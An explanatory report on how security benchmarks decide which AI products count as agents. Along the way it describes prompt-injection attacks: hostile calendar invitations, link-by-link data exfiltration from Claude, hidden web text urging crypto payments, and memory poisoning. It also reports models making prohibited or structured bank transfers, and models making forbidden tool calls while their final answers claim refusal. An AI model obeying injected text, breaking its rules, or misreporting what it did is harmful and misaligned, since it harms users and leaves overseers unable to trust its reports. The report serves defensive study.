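# Which AI products count as agents in security benchmarks

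## AI agents, chat tools and the platforms around them

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to pursue a goal, with limited human direction. It may read a mailbox, edit files, run code or pay a bill. A chat-only tool takes messages and returns text, but cannot change anything outside the conversation. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and they can look identical to a user.

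Security benchmarks for agents compare products by how well they withstand attacks, or by how much damage an attacker could do through them. Someone must first decide which products each benchmark will cover. Governments have also started to address the damage that agents could enable. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance jointly with the US National Security Agency and with Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. In it, the agencies warned that the autonomy of agents brings new risks, including privilege escalation (software gaining rights that nobody meant to give it) and gaps in accountability.

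### One request, two products

Suppose a user types "move my meeting and tell the others".

A chat-only tool receives only that sentence and cannot see the user's calendar. The model can ask which meeting the user means, draft a polite message, or explain how to reschedule an event in a common calendar program. The user must then open the calendar, move the meeting to Thursday, paste the draft into an email and send it. If the draft names the wrong day, the user can notice the mistake before anyone else reads it.

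An agent also needs scaffolding (also called a harness), the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *How the agent loop works*, in the developer documentation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes this loop. The scaffolding sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model answers with text, a request to use a tool, or both. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which responds again using the result. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool, and that answer goes to the user.

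To reschedule the meeting, the model might first request the user's calendar, then the free hours of the three other people, then a change to the event, and finally an email to all three. It then replies that the meeting is now on Thursday at ten and that everyone has been told. The system made four tool calls in response to one sentence from the user, and the last two calls changed something.

Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* explains that the model only emits a request, which the harness executes. The model therefore never accesses the calendar directly. Without tools, the same model can only write text, so readers can't tell from the model's name whether a product is an agent.

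Permissions apply after the model requests an action and before that action is carried out. A developer can approve some tools in advance, block others, and require a human's consent for the rest. A cautious setup would let the agent read the calendar freely but stop it before it moves the event or sends the email. According to Anthropic, when the scaffolding refuses a request, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

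The agent could use memory to identify "the others". Within a session, the model has access to the conversation so far. Persistent memory is information that a product keeps from one session and uses in later ones. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) examined a version of Google's Gemini assistants that had access to the running conversation and also had persistent memory, which drew on details the user had saved and on the user's files, emails and meetings.

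By the time it finishes, the agent has changed one calendar and three inboxes, which security specialists call external state. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public consultation by the US standards institute, limits its questions to agent systems that can affect external state, meaning they can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself". With the chat-only tool, only the user made such changes.

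### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In a prompt injection attack, someone writes text so that an AI system reading it will obey it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone inserts database commands through ordinary input. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which users directly trick a model into saying something embarrassing. The distinction matters here because the typical victim of an injection is the user, who has done nothing unusual.

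Prompt injection works because a model receives the user's request, its standing instructions and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of text, and cannot reliably tell which of them has authority. Developers can train models to give priority to some instructions, mark certain passages as data, or run detectors. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. It suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can manipulate into using its legitimate powers for the outsider's benefit.

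Suppose the user's calendar contains a hostile invitation whose description tells any assistant to forward the user's recent emails to an outside address. The chat-only tool receives this instruction only if the user pastes the invitation into the conversation. The model may well follow it, but can only write text, such as a wrong time, a strange sentence or an unsafe link. The agent receives the instruction during normal work, because its calendar tool fetches the invitation. If the model follows it, the model requests the email tool, and the scaffolding runs the tool and sends the emails to the outside address.

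When the same text makes the same model fail in the same way, the chatbot user gets a bad answer and the agent user loses a mailbox. Anthropic (2026) draws this contrast between chatbots and agents in its reply to the NIST consultation and attributes the difference to factors outside the model. It lists four layers (model, tools, harness and the environment in which the agent runs) and argues that the harness and environment determine how much harm a failure causes. Harm done through tools is also harder to undo. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but cannot restore a file that the agent has already deleted.

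In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider an email and calendar assistant much like the one above, and assume the attacker can only send the victim an email or an invitation. With that alone, the attacker can try to copy out confidential plans, write to a colleague in the victim's name, or hide an urgent message. Nassi and colleagues carried out similar attacks on Gemini assistants, which were already in daily use. Using their own accounts, they got the assistants to delete calendar events, open the windows in an apartment and switch on its boiler. Google responded with confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection. Other attackers are after money. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler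 had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Willison's "lethal trifecta", from June 2025, is the combination that makes data theft easy: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The meeting agent has all three, because it reads the inbox, receives invitations from strangers, and sends email. Removing any one of them stops the theft, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which Willison discusses in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, restricts outgoing network requests for this reason. It doesn't remove the injected text, which can still make an answer wrong.

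The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it doesn't cover every kind of loss. For example, an injected instruction can make a system delete a meeting if the system reads untrusted content and has a tool that can write to the calendar, even if it has no access to private data and no way to send data out.

Chat products can also be tricked into leaking private data. Ordinary Claude chat remembers past conversations and can fetch web pages, so it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out through the addresses it visits. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited this with a website that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following links letter by letter. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links found on pages it had fetched.

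Asking users to approve each risky step offers limited protection because people approve too much. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has an automatic mode that vets actions in the user's place and would have blocked 89% of those commands. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in that mode. These results are much better than anyone could have reported a year earlier, but they cover only one product in one mode. Willison still doubts that any version of the mode could stop a malicious software package disguised as a routine step in running tests.

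### Marketplaces, social networks and builders

Some products are marketed as "agents" but don't run the agent loop on anyone's behalf. Host platforms are services that offer or run other people's agents, or let those agents interact with each other.

An agent marketplace distributes agents or add-ons for them. Many of the add-ons are skills, which are packages of instructions and resources that teach an agent a particular task. ClawHub, for example, offers skills for the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The marketplace doesn't read users' calendars, but a bad skill downloaded from it may end up in an agent that does. Anthropic advises users to test any connector from outside its reviewed directory in an isolated environment before using it.

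On an agent social network such as Moltbook, agents post and reply to one another through their accounts. The site hosts the posts, but the agents run elsewhere. Every post is untrusted content for the agents that read it.

An agent builder lets customers assemble their own agents from supplied parts. One example is ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reported a warning that attackers could use it to create malicious agents. Two customers can use the same builder to make very different products, such as an assistant that answers questions about holiday rules and one that can change the payroll.

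### Three kinds of benchmark

People use the word "benchmark" for different kinds of project. One kind, the behavioural test, runs a system against attacks and records what it does. For example, a tester plants a message in a simulated inbox telling the agent to send a forbidden email, gives the agent a harmless task, and checks whether it sends the email. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 behavioural safety benchmarks for agents from 2023 to 2026, excluding tests that only look for toxic text. Behavioural tests need a rule about which systems to include. A chat-only tool would pass the inbox test every time because it cannot send email, so it would rank first without having resisted any attack.

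Even among systems that belong in security benchmarks, results depend heavily on the test. Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four benchmarks and found that agreement between the rankings was only 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical order). Some disagreement is to be expected because the benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, but with agreement this low, a model's rank on one benchmark does little to predict its rank on another.

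A scorecard rates products from public documents, without attacking them. According to a notice in Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), the company's AI Risk Quadrant of June 2026 rates 100 enterprise agents and comes with an open methodology that buyers can use in procurement. Adversa AI calls the rating independent, though it also sells security products for agents. A loosely defined list makes the ratings hard to compare, because a tool that cannot act will look safer than one that can, and a marketplace may have no tool permissions of its own to rate.

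Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* without ranking them. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources and correspondence with developers, and ran no experiments. Their results are mostly counts. For example, only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations specific to the agent. That fraction describes only these 30, which the researchers chose from 95 candidates with wide use and influence in mind. The same count in another catalogue they mention, which holds over 600 systems, could give a very different fraction.

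### No agreed definition

The field has not settled on a definition of "agent", so such lists cannot take their rule from one. Cybernetics, reinforcement learning (training systems by reward) and software engineering have all used the word, and Staufer and colleagues call the resulting definitions "nebulous". Anthropic told NIST that the lack of a settled definition is in some ways healthy while designs are still changing.

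*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating agency as a spectrum. It is an account of a meeting of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington in October 2025. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) offers such a scale, with five levels. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code.

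This seems right as a description of the technology. The meeting agent would be a little less of an agent if it could only read the calendar, and a little more of one if it also booked the room. But a list either includes a product or leaves it out, so whoever compiles it has to choose a cutoff somewhere on the spectrum. Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, Tabassi and colleagues would ask what functions it can perform and what vulnerabilities it introduces. A benchmark can check these properties for each product.

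## Choosing the properties to test for: tools, memory and autonomous action

An inclusion rule is the written test for deciding whether a product enters a benchmark. The rule should include a property if products with that property can fail in ways that other products cannot, or fail much more often. The usual candidates are tools, persistent memory and the ability to act without a person's approval. The best evidence comes from adding a single property to a model and seeing what changes. Researchers have done this fairly well for tools and memory, but hardly at all for autonomy.

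### The same model with and without tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two models the same requests at a simulated bank. The bank's rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited structuring (splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay under the cap). Each model received the rules and a request in both chatbot mode and agent mode. In chatbot mode it could only answer in text, while in agent mode it also had one tool that transferred money and another that wrote to a log.

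Agent mode had two versions. The software recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through in the "Soft World", and blocked them in the "Hard World". Every request was an ordinary instruction from a user, with no attacker involved. Some requests added no pressure, while others presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, claimed an administrator's authority or described an emergency. Fifty requests of each of these five kinds, in three conditions and with two models, made 1,500 runs.

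Llama 3.1 70B never gave an answer that broke the rules in chatbot mode, but it usually broke them when it had tools. The table shows how often each model made or attempted a prohibited transfer in agent mode.

| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 63% | 0% |
| "Internal adjustment" | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic needed first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
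| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

One request was to move $2,000 as an internal correction. The chatbot answered that the amount exceeded the limit. With tools in the Soft World, the model announced and made two separate transfers of $1,000, which the rules prohibited as structuring. In the Hard World, it tried to send the whole $2,000 and the software stopped it.

A chatbot cannot transfer money, so its rate of prohibited transfers had to be zero, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. It is more informative to compare what a model says in chatbot mode with what it does in agent mode. The difference is stark for Llama but less clear for Mistral than the abstract suggests. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text. However, Mistral's text answers broke the rules in 18% of the arithmetic requests, 18% of the emergency requests and 2% of the authority requests. In emergencies, Mistral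 broke the rules exactly as often without tools as with them, so the tools didn't make its decisions any worse, but they did let it make the prohibited transfers instead of only advising them.

I would also set aside one of the paper's other conclusions.

On the arithmetic requests, Llama attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of Hard World runs and completed them in 41% of Soft World runs. The software blocked nothing in Soft World, so guardrails cannot explain the gap, although Yu and colleagues attribute it to guardrails that suppressed harm.

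### Six models and a misleading spread

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were current in February 2026, three from US companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three from Chinese companies (GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2). The scenarios covered six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, finance and law, and produced 17,420 usable runs. In most runs, a user pressed the model to do something forbidden, such as pulling up patient records. The tools were mock-ups that returned invented data, so the benchmark recorded what a model attempted.

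Cartagena and Teixeira's main measure is the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden tool call. With neutral standing instructions, Claude scored 80% and the other five models scored between 21% and 33%. Claude scored high mainly because it called no tool in 74% of its runs, and a run without tool calls cannot contain a forbidden one. In most of its other runs, it attempted a forbidden call. DeepSeek called no tool in only 7% of its runs. When the researchers counted only runs with at least one tool call, all six models scored between 11% and 24%.

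They conclude that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools rather than following policy better. That may be a little harsh, because a model that recognises a forbidden request and refuses at once also makes no tool call, so the narrower count excludes good refusals along with mere reluctance to use tools. DeepSeek's results show why the distinction is still worth making. Its score rose from 21% to 50% when its instructions urged it to use tools, largely because it then used fewer of them, for reasons nobody has explained.

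Either interpretation has the same consequence for an inclusion rule, because a chat-only tool would score 100% on this measure, as it would on the inbox test.

The study also found that a model's final answer does not reliably show what the model did. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final answer in 266 runs, but it had already made a forbidden call in 211 of them. When the instructions stressed safety, there were still 219 such cases across the six models. Some of these models may have fetched the data and then declined to pass it on, which is a milder failure, but they had still sent the query. A tester who read only the final answers would have counted all of these runs as refusals.

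*Mind the GAP*, however, compares text with tool calls within the same runs. It has no chatbot condition, so it cannot show how the six models would have answered without tools.

### Attacks on a working assistant

In both of those experiments, the pressure came from the user. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, where the user is the victim. They built 120 cases around realistic workplaces, with files, email archives and databases, and ran them mainly on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant. Each case hid hostile content in one skill file, email or web page that the agent would encounter during normal work. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

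Attack success rates across five models ranged from 40% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75% (GPT-5.1). Averaged over all the setups tested, attacks succeeded 69% of the time through skill files, 61% through email and 38% through web pages. Success also depended on the kind of action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of the relevant cases, but both models often leaked data.

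Wei and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent frameworks. The overall success rate rose from 40.0% in OpenClaw to 48.6% in Nanobot, one of the two, and they attribute the 8.6-point difference to the scaffolding alone. However, the frameworks may have been tested on different sets of cases. Each channel has 40 cases, with one majority result per case, but Nanobot's reported 33.3% for web pages is not a whole number of cases out of 40.

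The conclusion of *CLAWSAFETY* contrasts these success rates with models "refusing harmful chat requests", but its main results include no chat runs, so they don't measure how much of the failure the tools caused. The paper is still good evidence of what attackers can do to an agent that has tools.

### Newer models, and two effects of tools

Developers have since replaced nearly all of these models. Llama 4 has followed Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V4 has followed V3 and V3.2, and GPT-6 has followed GPT-5.1 and 5.2. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have succeeded the versions in the experiments, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5. Mistral 7B dates from 2023. The percentages therefore describe older systems, and the pattern may not hold in newer ones.

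Putting a model inside a harness can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests, and this effect persists in part in a newer model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of the plain requests alone and 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. For the much newer GPT-6-Luna, none of the five harnesses raised compliance with plain requests. But when an automated attacker kept rewording each request in response to the model's answers, GPT-6-Luna complied with 2% of requests alone and 8% to 30% inside the harnesses.

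Tools can make a model behave worse, and they can make the same bad behaviour do more damage. The size of the first effect varies between studies. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that tool use raised the rate of failed refusals by 5.7 percentage points on average. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) tested nine small models on the same web content, either fetched through a tool or included in the user's message. Eight gave more harmful answers after the tool call, but the largest difference was a third of a point on a five-point scale.

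Sometimes an agent loop has almost no effect on measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six models through 60,112 evaluations, both directly and inside three kinds of scaffolding. A standard agent loop with a calculator, a text search over the prompt and a scratchpad, but no tools that reached the outside world, lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points. A different scaffold, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points, but it also removed the answer options from most of the multiple-choice questions. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and needless refusals, so the results don't carry over directly to attacks. They do suggest that a loop without consequential tools is a weak reason to treat a product differently.

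Developers may also be able to repair much of the bad behaviour. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool Specifications Matter* that a small Llama model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot but only 3% of the same requests as an agent. They added the parts of the agent's input one at a time and traced most of the change in the model's internal refusal signals to the tool descriptions. The format of those descriptions mattered more than their content. Models usually receive them as structured code, and rewriting them as plain text restored much of the model's ability to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A safeguard based on this finding judges each request using the plain-text descriptions, then gives the model the structured ones to carry out the task. Across four models, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 24% to 71% and cut successful injections from 26%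 to 2.5%.

Fixing a model's behavior does not remove the power that tools give a product. A payment agent whose model behaves perfectly today can still send money, and an attacker who finds a new trick tomorrow can use that power. An inclusion rule should therefore test for tools because of what they allow a product to do. This reason will still hold if the next generation of models is as careful with tools as without them.

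The test should also include tools that only read information. *NetInjectBench* (2026) examined agents that help to run computer networks. An unprotected agent made unsafe changes to access lists in 83% of cases, and a fixed rule that blocked the most dangerous configuration tool ended these changes. The rule did not protect sensitive network information, which the agent exposed in every relevant case because the tool for reading it remained available. There were few such cases, but in general an agent that can look up secrets can reveal them without changing any settings.

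### Memory prolongs an attack

Many ordinary chat products now remember their users, so researchers can study memory separately from other tools. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could plant a false memory about a user through a document that the assistant processes. They then opened a new conversation without the document and checked whether the false memory influenced the assistant's responses. The six models they tested included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

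They measured three stages separately, because the attack fails if any of them fails.

- **Storage.** When the model itself decided what to save, it stored false memories about preferences or beliefs in 64% of attempts (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 99.8% (GPT-5.5). False memories meant to steer later actions were harder to plant in every model, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of them.
- **Retrieval.** If the later conversation touched on the same subject, the system brought up the false memory at least 90% of the time. On unrelated subjects, it did so in 3% to 18% of cases.
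- **Use.** Once retrieved, the memory swayed 42% to 85% of related chats and 60% to 89% of related agent tasks.

With all three stages combined, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related chats and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. The range for agents is wide mostly because the models handled storage so differently.

Memory affects security even in a product that only chats, but the damage depends on what else the product can do. Pulipaka and colleagues give the example of a false memory that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, which would bias later shopping advice. Their more serious example is a false memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. A chat-only product could mention that address in an answer, while an agent that can upload files could send them there.

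Saving a memory would not count as an action under NIST's test, which covers persistent changes outside the system, because the change stays inside the product. One could argue that it should count, since the assistant often saves the memory through a tool and the change lasts. But a rule that counted it would include any chatbot that stores its user's name, and the list would then contain many products that cannot access a file or an account.

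Memory mainly affects how long an attack lasts. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that tricks an agent into forwarding an invoice to a stranger. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as the user's preference and forward every invoice from then on.

One study tested five memory systems by exposing an agent to hostile text once and then giving it a series of ordinary tasks. With a simple version of the attack, the agent obeyed the text in 21% to 25% of runs during the session in which it was exposed. It obeyed again in 8% to 21% of the later tasks, depending on the memory system, and these later failures would not have happened without memory.

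The same study gives a reason to keep memory out of the inclusion rule. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the agent obeyed in at most 5.3% of later tasks. The rate for one system, Letta, fell to zero, from 46% in an earlier test with stronger attacks. Knowing only that a product has memory therefore tells us little about the risk, which also depends on how the memory is designed and how much it already holds. A benchmark can examine both after admitting a product.

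### Autonomy and the limits of approval

In the chat version of the meeting example, the user copied a draft into an email. They knew what the message was for, and had time to notice that it named the wrong day and decide not to send it. When software acts directly on the model's output, the user doesn't get this chance to check it. The message goes out with the mistake, and the agent may have taken three more steps based on it before anyone looks.

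Approval prompts are meant to restore the check, but they do so only partly, because clicking "approve" takes much less thought than doing the task. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. It is more worrying that people approved most of the dangerous commands the company planted in a test. The developer site Hyrax reports that people stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

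Hyrax also reports that the same product's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People apparently do exercise judgement when they are shown something they can evaluate, but most approval prompts don't show them that. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that the typical prompt in products on the market shows a raw command on a single line.

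*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the user's review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had not made the consequences clear. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as trust, since it may reflect tiredness or a deadline. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action.

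Removing human approval can even make a product safer. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped most of the dangerous commands that people approved. The May 2026 review of approval designs found no product in use that screened actions by risk, but by August Anthropic had made its classifier the default on several plans. A sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, also lets the agent work without constant prompts. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as high-maintenance, because someone must configure the sandbox for each new capability.

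Blocking an action also doesn't stop the model from trying it. When Cartagena and Teixeira turned on software that blocked forbidden tool calls, leaks of personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They detected no drop in attempts, although with their sample they could have missed a drop of less than about 10 points.

Including autonomy in the rule would separate products that act from those that only propose actions. However, autonomy is often a setting that users can change at any time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, though they also interrupt the agent more often. If approval prompts kept a product off the list, the same coding agent would qualify for some customers and not for others. The evidence on approval also gives no good reason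 to exempt products that use these prompts.

### Which property carries the most weight

Without tools, the meeting agent could not send the user's mailbox to a stranger, even if it remembered a false preference and kept running its loop. Without persistent memory, it could still send the mailbox, though the attacker might have to repeat the attack in a later session. If the agent needed approval before each step, the user might catch the attack, but the evidence suggests that most users would approve the step without checking it.

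Tools are therefore the most important of the three properties, and the only one a rule must include. Autonomy makes tools more dangerous by removing a chance to stop a harmful action, and memory does so by giving one attack many opportunities. Both should be considered when assessing a product that is already on the list.

A serious objection to this ranking is that people act on what chatbots tell them. A person can follow bad medical advice, make a payment that a chatbot wrongly approved or paste a harmful command into a terminal. Mistral's rule-breaking answers at the simulated bank would have caused a real violation if an employee had followed them. A false memory in a chat product can distort a user's decisions for months.

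Cartagena and Teixeira point out that someone can still ignore a harmful text, while a tool call may be irreversible. With a chatbot, the attacker must also persuade a person to carry out the harmful step each time, using that person's own access. An agent's tools provide the access and carry out the step, so a benchmark needs to measure different things for agents and chatbots. Leaving a chatbot off an agent list doesn't mean it is safe, and tests of harmful or misleading text are a better way to cover it.

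Relying on a person to carry out a chatbot's suggestions offers little protection when doing so takes almost no effort. A programmer who pastes a chatbot's command into a terminal without reading it is about as weak a safeguard as one who clicks "approve" on an agent's command. A rule that defines agents by their tools would exclude the chatbot because it cannot run the command, even though the damage to the programmer's files could be the same.

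## Writing the inclusion rule: how published lists draw the line

At least five projects have written rules for which AI systems count as agents, and no two use the same test. Two are lists of products, and the others are a government consultation, a study of user interfaces and a survey of marketing. Each project chose thresholds to suit its own purpose, so a security benchmark that copies one may adopt conditions that have little to do with security.

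### Two lists with four properties each

Adversa AI requires a product in its AI Risk Quadrant to have at least two of four properties: autonomous action, tool use, persistent memory, and multi-step task decomposition (breaking a job into smaller steps). The product must also have "meaningful real-world adoption" and enough public evidence to score most of the ten factors on the company's attack-surface scale. The company excludes "purely chat-based" products, retired products, and products with no public security evidence. The rule sets no numerical threshold for adoption and does not define "purely chat-based", so two people applying it could easily disagree about either.

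The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, requires all four of its properties.

| Property | What a product must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Perform most tasks independently, at level 2 or higher on a five-level scale |
| Goal complexity | Reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, starting from a high-level request |
| Environmental interaction | Write to a computer and choose which tools to use |
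| Generality | Handle loosely specified instructions and adapt to new tasks |

These tests are more precise than the Quadrant's, and a second person could check most of them against a product's documentation. However, generality has no threshold, and the autonomy threshold does not match its description.

The five levels come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines them by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand. At level 2 the two share the planning and the work. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user, at level 4 it asks only for approval in risky situations, and at level 5 the user can only watch. Level 2 involves more back-and-forth with the user than any other level. Yet the Index describes its autonomy test as working with "minimal human oversight" and without continuous user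 input, which sounds much more like level 3. Applying the level 2 threshold will therefore admit products that the written description would exclude.

### Counting the combinations

If each of the four properties is a plain yes or no, there are 16 possible combinations. Six have exactly two properties, four have exactly three, and one has all four. The "any two" rule therefore admits 11 of the 16 combinations, while the "all four" rule admits one.

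| Rule | Combinations admitted, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| At least one property | 15 |
| At least two | 11 |
| At least three | 5 |
| All four | 1 |
| Tool use, with or without the others | 8 |
| Tool use and at least one other | 7 |

This comparison covers only strictness, because the two projects chose different properties. Both test for autonomy. Tool use in the Quadrant roughly corresponds to environmental interaction in the Index, and task decomposition to goal complexity. But only the Quadrant tests for memory, and only the Index tests for generality. Real products also aren't spread evenly over the 16 combinations, so the Quadrant's rule doesn't necessarily admit eleven times as many products.

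Some of the combinations may not exist, because a product can hardly act on its own without a tool. If autonomous action always requires tools, four combinations are impossible, and "any two" admits eight of the remaining twelve. Seven of those eight include tools, and the other has only memory and task decomposition.

Suppose a study planner remembers a student's exam dates and weak subjects between sessions and breaks the syllabus into weekly tasks. It cannot open a file, read a calendar or send a message. It has two of the four properties, which is enough to meet the required count. An attacker who planted a false memory could spoil the student's timetable, but could not use the planner to reach anything else.

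Adversa AI's exclusion of purely chat-based products would presumably remove the planner, which the property count alone would let in. Many ordinary chat assistants now have persistent memory, and most can break a task into steps when a user asks, so they could also reach two properties without any tools. The exclusion also depends on the product's interface. If the planner displayed its weekly tasks on a dashboard, it would no longer be purely chat-based, even though it still couldn't take any actions.

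The count also excludes some products that should be on the list. For example, an email assistant might read one message, draft one reply, send it when the user clicks "approve", and then forget everything. Its only counted property is tool use, so it stays off the list. Yet a hostile message could change what the assistant writes or whom it writes to, and the evidence on approval prompts suggests that many users would click "approve" without noticing.

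Requiring tool use would correct both mistakes. If tool use alone is enough, the rule admits eight of the 16 combinations, including the email assistant. Requiring at least one other property as well admits only seven and excludes the email assistant again, which seems a poor choice for a security benchmark.

### How many steps, and what they change

A rule that tests for action has to specify how much action is enough. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, analysed 22 systems that met four conditions. Each system had to be open to the public or documented in detail, have a graphical or command-line interface, plan and act over at least two steps, and use tools for actions that a language model cannot perform alone. The Index requires three tool calls. Kevin Feng worked on both rules, so they are not independent, and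 he also worked on the scale of autonomy levels.

For security, a minimum of two tool calls is easier to justify than three. In a typical prompt injection, the agent makes one tool call that brings in the hostile text and another that carries out the attacker's instruction. A product that can do this is exposed even if it can never make a third call. Some products, such as an agent that starts work whenever an email arrives, need only one call because the hostile text reaches the model before it has called any tool.

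NIST sets no minimum number of steps. In addition to its test of external state, its consultation describes an agent system as a model with scaffolding that lets it take "a range of discretionary actions". The word "discretionary" excludes, for example, a mail program that pastes whatever a model writes into an automatic reply. Every reply changes external state, but the model chooses only the words. A hostile email could make it send an embarrassing reply, but could not make it open a file or write to anyone other than the sender. The Index would also exclude this program, because its model chooses no tools.

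The consultation also excludes general comments on chatbots, and on systems that look up documents before answering, unless they are set up to act autonomously. Without this exclusion, the test of external state, read literally, would cover every chatbot that can open a link. When an assistant fetches a web page, the server usually records the address, and that record is a lasting change outside the system. Ayush Paul used such records to get Claude to spell out a user's name one link at a time. NIST was only setting the scope for comments, so it could leave the test somewhat vague, but a benchmark has to either include or exclude each product.

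*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats. This gives some support to treating agents separately, though those who respond to a consultation on agent security are probably more inclined than most to see novel threats.

Both "write access" and "external state" miss products that only read. An agent that can look up a company's network settings but cannot change them would fail the Index's test, although it can still leak them. The interface study includes such products because it counts any tool that does something a bare model cannot. Its 22 systems include Ai2 ScholarQA, which searches and summarises scientific papers, and the "deep research" products of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. However, a calculator would also count as a tool, so a tool test for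 security should also cover what the tool can access.

### Conditions that have nothing to do with agency

Many products fail to make a list for reasons unrelated to whether they can act. The four properties were only part of the screening that took Staufer and colleagues from 95 candidates to 30. Each product also had to pass at least one of three impact tests:

- at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub for an open-source project
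- a developer worth at least $1 billion
- a developer that belongs to one of several named groups, such as the Frontier Model Forum, or has signed certain safety commitments

Finally, the product had to be publicly available, work without software engineering by the customer, and be general-purpose. The last condition excluded GitHub Copilot as a coding-only product. Anthropic also advertises Claude Code as a coding agent, but it qualified because it can perform general tasks by writing code.

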